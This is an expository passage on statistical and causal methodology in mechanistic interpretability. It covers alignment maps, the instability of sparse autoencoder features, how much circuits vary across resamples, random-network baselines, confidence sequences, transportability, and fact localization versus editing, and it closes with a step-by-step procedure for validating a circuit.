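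One test on indirect object identification (IOI) used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm that stores the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. An untrained model has no learned procedure for IOI, so the map must have supplied one.

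The theorem doesn't cover those untrained models, because they fail the task. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel, so the model still gives the wrong answer. But IIA is measured on runs with a swap, and in those runs a trained map can produce the right answer.

The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. The map for the tiny network, for instance, fixes one known failure but would not fix another. In the object-comparing task, even the nonlinear maps stayed near 50 per cent for an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. In IOI, the maps did well on new prompts but failed when the test prompts used names absent from training.

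### What a linear map assumes

Restricting the map to rotations rules out the trick that made $H_1$ fit, because a rotation applies the same rule to every activation and can't move one point while leaving the rest in place. Success with a rotation is therefore evidence about how the network arranges its information. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy and approached 100 per cent only at the end. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout training, even before the model had learned anything.

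This restriction depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks store each variable in a linear subspace of their activations. Like the assumption of "no unmeasured confounding" in a study of job training, the hypothesis rules out alternatives that the data can't. If it is false for some variable, a failed search with rotations doesn't show that the network lacks that variable.

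Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work that used linear methods to locate variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and many other tasks. But they also cite Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024), who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks stored a symbol's identity as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. One direction can then hold the same symbol at several positions, and no rotation can separate them. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. Language models do store the days of the week in a circle, but a two-dimensional linear subspace can contain a circle.

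Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when a researcher has reason to expect linear storage. They share the intuition that the Pythia results favour the linear hypothesis, but admit they can't justify it formally. The IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so these maps may also partly learn the task.

Linearity also doesn't make an explanation unique. The algorithm-first search for XOR found 159 perfect alignments, even though it matched steps directly with neurons, which is stricter than allowing rotations. Makelov and colleagues found an effective linear direction in an MLP with random weights.

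### SAE features and the limits of sparsity

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) face a similar problem, because different sets of features can describe the same activations about equally well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a unique, complete set of features that can't be broken into smaller parts. They compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, by copying features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some copied features improved the rebuilt activations because they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, so the smaller sets of features were incomplete. Others made the rebuilt activations worse because the smaller SAE already had that information and now counted it twice.

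Larger SAEs have a different problem in that they also merge concepts into single features. When Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the feature directions of a large one, a feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The penalty on active features encourages this merging. Suppose an activation is the sum of perpendicular "blue" and "square" directions, each of length 1. Separate features reconstruct it with a value of 1 each, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" feature reconstructs it equally well with a value of $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. With three colours and three shapes, the penalty therefore favours nine merged features over the six basic ones if the SAE has enough room for them.

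Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose. They recommend trying several on the task at hand.

Even at a fixed size, the features depend on the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing if another run had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. The two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, any of which might explain the gap.

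The average of 75 per cent combines many features in the GPT-2 study that came back in nearly every run with a smaller group that came back in almost none. Few were in between. Deleting stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to the surface of the text. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent of stable features. A researcher who trains several SAEs can therefore identify the less reliable features and treat claims about them with more caution.

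Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupied similar subspaces. They suggest that each run learns different axes within a shared region. However, that region's effective dimension is about 60 per cent of the activation space's dimension, so sharing it does little to determine any single direction.

Causal representation learning, a field that studies when data determine hidden variables, explains why an SAE's training objective leaves so much open. As Joshi and colleagues point out, reconstruction error alone can't distinguish a set of features from a mixture of them. If $\phi$ is the encoder, $\psi$ the decoder and $R$ any invertible transformation, then

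$$\psi\big(R^{-1}(R\,\phi(a))\big) = \psi(\phi(a))$$

so mixing the features with $R$ and unmixing them before decoding rebuilds the activation equally well. A sparsity penalty makes some mixtures worse than others, but it doesn't guarantee that the best one matches the variables the researcher wants. The usual goal in this field is to recover the true variables $c$ up to their order and scale:

$$\phi(a) = P D c$$

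where $P$ reorders the variables and $D$ rescales them. Proofs that a method achieves this typically require data from several different interventions on the variables. One method, the sparse shift autoencoder, instead trains on pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. It recovers the concepts that vary, provided that they don't always vary together.

Joshi and colleagues add that steering a model may require knowing only the subspace that contains a group of related concepts, whereas editing one piece of knowledge requires knowing the individual variables. If two SAEs divide the same small subspace differently, the difference would matter for editing but not for steering.

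### Whether uniqueness matters

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem about unrestricted maps but defend a permissive definition of implementation. On their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a stated class of maps. Even a strange map gives a researcher control in principle, because each intervention on the algorithm corresponds to an intervention on the network that has the predicted effect. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

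Their example uses the task of comparing two pairs of objects, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Suppose a circuit checks whether the first pair matches ($D_1$), then computes the final answer ($D_2$) directly from all four objects, without ever checking the second pair. The second pair matches exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal, so a map can still construct "the second pair matches" from those two variables. Under this map, the circuit implements an algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results. To change "the first pair matches" while leaving "the second pair matches" alone, a researcher would have to overwrite $D_1$ and also alter how the circuit computes $D_2$.

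Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the two-check algorithm. As with the choice of variables, Geiger, Harding and Icard appeal to how well an explanation predicts what happens on new inputs and after further training. If an explanation's variables don't reflect how the network works, there is little reason to expect them to behave as predicted with new kinds of objects. The nonlinear maps for IOI failed on new names, which fits this account. But researchers can't use this account to decide in advance which maps to allow, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the answer to vary between systems and tasks.

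Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a stricter view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, namely its computations over learned representations, and that researchers should extract it. Reproducing the network's outputs gives an explanation only behavioural faithfulness. What they call explanatory faithfulness depends on how closely the explanation's intermediate states match the network's activations at each layer.

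Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard is more demanding than circuit faithfulness, but it still faces the problem of alignment maps. A state such as "the repeated name came first" isn't a list of numbers, so someone has to decide which activations match it. If any map is allowed, the absurd algorithm with $Q$ could pass this test too. The standard therefore also needs a restriction on the map, such as linearity, or a test on new inputs.

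Others doubt that researchers need a unique explanation. Joshi and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and colleagues to judge interpretability by results on proxy tasks, which researchers choose because success would help with an ultimate goal. If a method detects deception reliably, for example, it may not matter whether another account of the model's internals fits equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, as long as researchers say which practical goals their explanation serves.

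Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite probes built on SAE features that worked on their training data and then failed on different data. A deception detector that responds to nervous wording would have the same weakness. Their argument is right about uses that go beyond the tested cases, which include most uses in safety, but it doesn't show that the explanation must be unique. Rival explanations that agree on every case the detector will be used on can remain unresolved, and someone who favours proxies can address the other rivals by choosing harder proxies.

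Explanatory pluralism is the view in the philosophy of science that several explanations of one thing can be legitimate because they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. This applies to the two accounts of IOI, one in terms of heads and the other in terms of features, but not to the XOR results, where Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the method of simplification the same.

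Some theories, such as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, describe the world differently but make the same predictions for every experiment. Rival explanations of a network, by contrast, usually agree only on the experiments already run. Since researchers can intervene on any activation, further experiments can distinguish many of these explanations.

### Narrowing the field

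Researchers can rule out some rival explanations by starting with the simplest maps and reporting how the IIA changes as the maps become more complex. If an algorithm fits with whole neurons or a rotation, the map had little capacity to produce the fit by itself. If it fits only with an eight-layer nonlinear map, the result is weak evidence that the network implements the algorithm, because a map of that kind also aligned the IOI algorithm with untrained models.

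Researchers should repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, using the same kind of map, amount of training data and number of dimensions. A similar interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in both networks would mean that the score reflects the search and not what the network learned. A separate check, testing on names, objects and sentence patterns that the search never used, revealed a failure that ordinary new prompts had missed.

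Requiring one explanation to cover several tasks can also eliminate rivals, and adding a task never creates new ones. For example, a subspace that holds the position of the repeated name should have the same effect on prompts that call for the repeated name instead of the other one. The decline that Méloux and colleagues observed came instead from changing what the network learned to do, but it suggests that networks with many tasks may have fewer rival explanations to begin with.

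The most direct method is to find an intervention for which the remaining explanations predict different results. In the XOR circuit, for example, a researcher could set the NAND neuron to 0, its value on the input $(1,1)$, and the NOR neuron to 1, its value on $(0,0)$. The second-layer neuron should then be 1 if it computes "NAND or NOR" and 0 if it copies NAND. However, no real input produces that combination, so the result might show only how the network behaves in a state it never normally enters. A patch between prompts that differ in one respect is less likely to cause this problem, and Wang and colleagues used one to rule out the explanation that the S-Inhibition heads pass on only the repeated name.

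Rival explanations with separately trained maps are harder to compare because each map produces different patched activations for the same pair of prompts. Researchers can still train both maps on the same data, freeze them, and test which one stays accurate on new names and sentence patterns.

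## Estimating effects and carrying them to new prompts

A patched run gives the exact effect of a patch on one prompt, but the estimand is usually the average effect over a population of prompt pairs. Researchers can run only a sample of those pairs, so their estimate of the average has sampling error.

The margin of error depends on what counts as an independent draw. Wang and colleagues made their IOI prompts by filling 15 sentence patterns with names, places and objects. A margin of error calculated from 1,000 of these prompts covers new fillings of the same 15 patterns. For a claim about this kind of English sentence in general, the sample size is closer to 15.

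Choosing components and scoring them on the same prompts biases their scores. Suppose that each of 144 heads has an effect that averages zero over the population and varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. On 100 prompts, each head's average has a standard error of 0.1. If the errors are independent, about seven heads will pass a 5 per cent significance test, and the highest-scoring head will typically score about 0.26. On new prompts, its score would average zero. The bias hardly matters for a head that scores 9.9, but it does matter for the many components near a cut-off.

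### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits depend on the sample and the settings. They first calculated the exact effects of single connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. For edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast gradient-based estimate of these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the approximation adds its own noise.

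They then searched for circuits repeatedly with EAP-IG, the version that averages gradients over several points, changing the data in three ways. They resampled the original prompts with replacement 100 times (a bootstrap), generated new prompts of the same kind, and paraphrased the prompts. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections found in both by the number found in either. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 15 would score 15/25, or 0.6. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits.

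| Task and model | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
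| Subject–verb agreement, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum bootstrap overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight combinations reaches it.

The bootstrap column probably exaggerates the problem. A bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a new sample, yet it changed the circuits more than new prompts did. For IOI in the base Llama model, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the network on 66 per cent of prompts, compared with 15 per cent for circuits found on new prompts. The tests may also have differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts. Circuits that disagree with the network this often would fail any faithfulness test, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that researchers would publish. The 0.67 for IOI in GPT-2 small is more informative, because those circuits disagreed with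 the network on only 11 per cent of prompts.

Changing the method's settings while keeping the data fixed also had large effects. For the Greater-Than task in the Instruct model, one setting gave a circuit of 10 connections, only three of which were in the most typical circuit, which had 28. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the network about equally often, on 20 and 19 per cent of prompts respectively.

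When Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits together used only 464 of 32,491 possible connections (counting each head's three kinds of input separately). Seven connections appeared in more than 70 per cent of the circuits. The circuits may share a stable core of connections while the rest vary, which an overlap score can hide because it weights all connections equally. Researchers can report how often each connection appears across resamples and limit their firmest claims to those that nearly always appear.

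### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the photographs. The analysis tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same kind of problem. They collect reports of methods that find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. The methods include probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches, causal abstraction and heat maps of the inputs that matter most to an answer. The alignment of an IOI algorithm with untrained Pythia models is one case.

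The analogy is imperfect because the salmon's brain contained no response to find, whereas a random network does carry information about its input. Different words still produce different activations, so a probe that reads the sentiment of a film review from a random network may be detecting information that is there. It would be a mistake to conclude that training put it there, and correcting for the number of tests would not prevent that mistake. Méloux and colleagues also think the problem is more fundamental than in the salmon study, because the evidence often fits several incompatible explanations.

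Their direct remedy is to apply the same method to $B$ randomised copies of the network. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network and $T_b$ the score on copy $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

They tried this on BERT with 20 random copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing in every trained layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

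The sentiment result is weaker than it looks because the test used only 20 random copies. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer had to beat every copy to pass at the 0.05 level. No layer could have passed after a Bonferroni correction for testing 12 layers, which would take at least 239 copies. The advantage over the random copies also grew in the later layers, which suggests that a larger test might have detected it.

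Méloux and colleagues regard beating a random network as a very low bar. Their broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a parameter to estimate. The researcher first states which causal questions the explanation should answer and how much weight each gets (a distribution $\mu$), which explanations are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer ($D$). The best explanation $e$ is the one with the lowest average error

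$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathcal{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

where $q(\mathcal{C})$ is the true answer to question $q$ about the network and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives. For an IOI circuit, the questions could be what the network outputs after various ablations, and the allowed explanations could be sets of heads.

Using more prompts reduces the sampling error in $L_\mu$, but it can't help choose between explanations with the same true error. In their proposal, Méloux and colleagues let the purpose of the study determine which questions to ask.

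### High scores for untrained features

Sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to label, so researchers often have a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activate it. They then score the description. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses a scoring method in which a language model sees texts with certain words marked and judges from the description whether those words activate the feature.

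They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smallest ones. As a control, they replaced each word in the trained model's input with fresh random numbers each time it appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the scoring method can detect some kinds of meaningless feature.

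Descriptions of random features can be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, and "activates on this word" is easy to state and check. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. A high score therefore shows only that a description predicts when a feature is active. To show that the feature reflects something the network learned, a researcher needs to compare it against the random copy as a baseline and measure how far it goes beyond single words.

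### Intervals that allow repeated checking

A 95 per cent confidence interval has a 5 per cent chance of missing the true value if the researcher calculates it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the answer looks clear, which raises that chance. Asiaee adapts confidence sequences to this problem, which are series of intervals that, with 95 per cent probability, all contain the true value, however often the researcher checks.

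The method needs a score between 0 and 1, so Asiaee cuts off patching scores outside that range. The researcher must also fix the population of prompts and interventions beforehand and draw from it at random. After $n$ draws, the simplest sequence puts this margin on either side of the average:

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, the total chance of error across all looks. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 2{,}000$, the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval based on the same inequality but valid for only a single look.

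A second construction is much tighter when scores vary little. For each candidate average $m$, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the true average differs from $m$. Each score $B_t$ multiplies the gambler's capital by $1 + \lambda_t(B_t - m)$, where the gambler chooses the bet $\lambda_t$ before seeing the score. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The researcher therefore rules out every $m$ for which the capital reaches 20. For example, if every score is 0.97 and the bet stays at 0.5, the capital against $m = 0.90$ grows by 3.5 per cent per prompt and passes 20 after 88 prompts.

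Asiaee's results on IOI are close to this. Restoring a 13-head circuit in corrupted runs of GPT-2 small recovered 97.2 per cent of the clean behaviour on average. The betting method needed 102 prompts to establish a recovery of at least 90 per cent, and the simpler method needed 1,875.

The guarantee covers only the stated average. A circuit of just three Name Mover heads passed the same threshold after 110 prompts, so passing doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Capping scores at 1 also changes the average being estimated. If a patch scores 1.4 on half the prompts and 0.6 on the rest, the cap lowers its average from 1.0 to 0.8.

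The choice of interventions matters as much, and an interval cannot show which interventions are the relevant ones to test. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Asiaee removed half the units of one layer and compared the reduced network with the original under swapped activations. The two networks agreed 99 per cent of the time when each remaining unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent.

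### Carrying an effect to another population

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability asks when a causal effect measured in one population can be calculated for another. Suppose a drug works better in older patients and a trial enrolled mostly young ones. If the effect at each age is the same in both populations, we can reweight the trial's results by the new population's ages:

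$$P^*(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(t), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here $z$ is age and the asterisk marks the new population. The formula fails if the drug works differently for people of the same age in the new population, or if the trial included no one of some age.

Suppose a patch lowers the logit difference by 4 when the recipient's name comes first and by 2 when it comes second. In a study with equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the average drop would be 3. In a collection where the recipient comes second in 80 per cent of prompts, the expected drop is $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.4$.

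A new prompt is by definition not in the sample, so $z$ can't be the whole prompt and has to be something coarser, such as name order. The researcher then has to assume that prompts with the same $z$ have the same average effect in both populations. Having the code doesn't establish that assumption, even though the same weights process every prompt. If developers train the model further, the weights change, and even the effect on an old prompt may be different.

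Joshi and colleagues attribute failures of model editing to unexamined transport assumptions. For instance, an edit that changes a model's answer to one question may not change its answer to a paraphrase. They leave open whether the theory can predict such failures before anyone makes the edit.

### A finding that carried over

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a variable located on familiar prompts helps predict errors on unfamiliar ones. It uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and five tasks, including IOI.

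For IOI, they used distributed alignment search to find a subspace for the position of the repeated name. To estimate whether the model's answer to a new prompt was correct, they copied the subspace's value from the run on that prompt into runs on several prompts that the model was known to answer correctly. If the model had computed the position properly on the new prompt, it should now answer each of the other prompts with the name in the corresponding position. The more often it did, the more likely they rated its answer to the new prompt to be correct.

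Changing the language of the names lowered the model's accuracy from 98 to 83 per cent. The method then ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the model's own confidence and 61 per cent for a probe trained on the last word of the prompt. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The method did best on eight of ten such changes to the five tasks. It was less useful where researchers knew little about the mechanism. On unaltered exam questions from many subjects, the model's confidence did slightly better.

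The result supports transport of the subspace, because a direction learned on familiar names still held the right variable for unfamiliar ones. It doesn't show that the model always uses the same mechanism on new prompts. The method works because it checks each prompt, and a failed check means the model's answer is probably wrong. Some early-layer subspaces had a high IIA but still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes the variables in them whether or not it answers correctly.

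### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a case where findings about where a model stores a fact didn't carry over to editing that fact. The study used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. To locate a fact, the researchers added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", then restored the clean MLP outputs a few layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. To edit it, they used ROME, a method that changes one MLP layer's weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

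Restoration effects barely predicted whether an edit would succeed, although edits should work best at layers with large effects if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. At layer 6, the usual place for these edits, the correlation between restoration effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the restoration effect raised this to 94.8.

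In Hase and colleagues' tests, ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer except the last, which left little variation for anything other than the layer to explain. But the restoration effect also predicted success poorly with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets, so this is unlikely to be the whole reason. A better explanation is that the two experiments measure different things. Restoring an activation shows where information about the true answer passes through on one run, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can install a false answer. When they designed an edit to resemble the restoration test, by training the model to give the true answer despite the noise, the restoration effect did predict success to some extent, though the choice of layer still mattered far more.

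The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location, is also unsafe. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) selected the 16 of Alpaca's 1,024 attention heads from which a probe could best tell true answers from false ones. Steering those heads made the model more truthful, and steering random sets of 16 had a much smaller effect, which looks like good evidence that the selected heads are special.

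The advantage depended on a weak kind of edit. The steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so heads with poor probes also got poor vectors. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The chosen heads then did about as well as training that could change every layer, but random sets were often just as good. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five each matched that result on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

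Every head can write to the residual stream, so with enough training many of them can deliver a signal that later layers use. This shows that a random baseline is fair only if the random components get an edit as carefully optimised as the chosen ones. The original 16 heads may still play a special part in the unedited model.

### A working procedure

For a circuit like the one for IOI, these results suggest the following steps.

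1. Write down the population of prompts, the intervention and the score before starting. Say whether the claim covers new names in the same sentence patterns or new patterns as well.
2. Split the data into a discovery set and a test set. If the claim covers new patterns, put whole patterns on one side or the other, since two fillings of one pattern are nearly the same prompt.
3. Search for the circuit on the discovery set only. Repeat the search on at least 100 resamples, resampling patterns if the claim covers new ones, and under several reasonable settings. Record how often each connection appears.
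4. Run the same search on networks with random weights, and compare the chosen components with random ones of the same type and number from similar layers. Give the baselines the same training and tuning.
5. Fix the final circuit, then score it on the test set with an interval. Use a confidence sequence if anyone will look at the results before the end.
6. Correct for the number of components tested. Dividing the allowed error by 144 for GPT-2 small's heads makes the simple single-look interval about 1.5 times as wide, so keeping the original width takes about 2.3 times as many prompts.
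7. Test the circuit on a second population, such as sentences from books, and report that result separately. If the effect differs, look for the feature of the prompts that accounts for the difference, and check it on prompts that played no part in finding it.

Few studies have enough compute to carry out every step on a large model. Holding back a test set requires no extra runs if the researcher divides the existing prompts before the search. Training many randomised baselines usually takes the most compute, and a study with only a few should present them as a rough comparison instead of a significance test.
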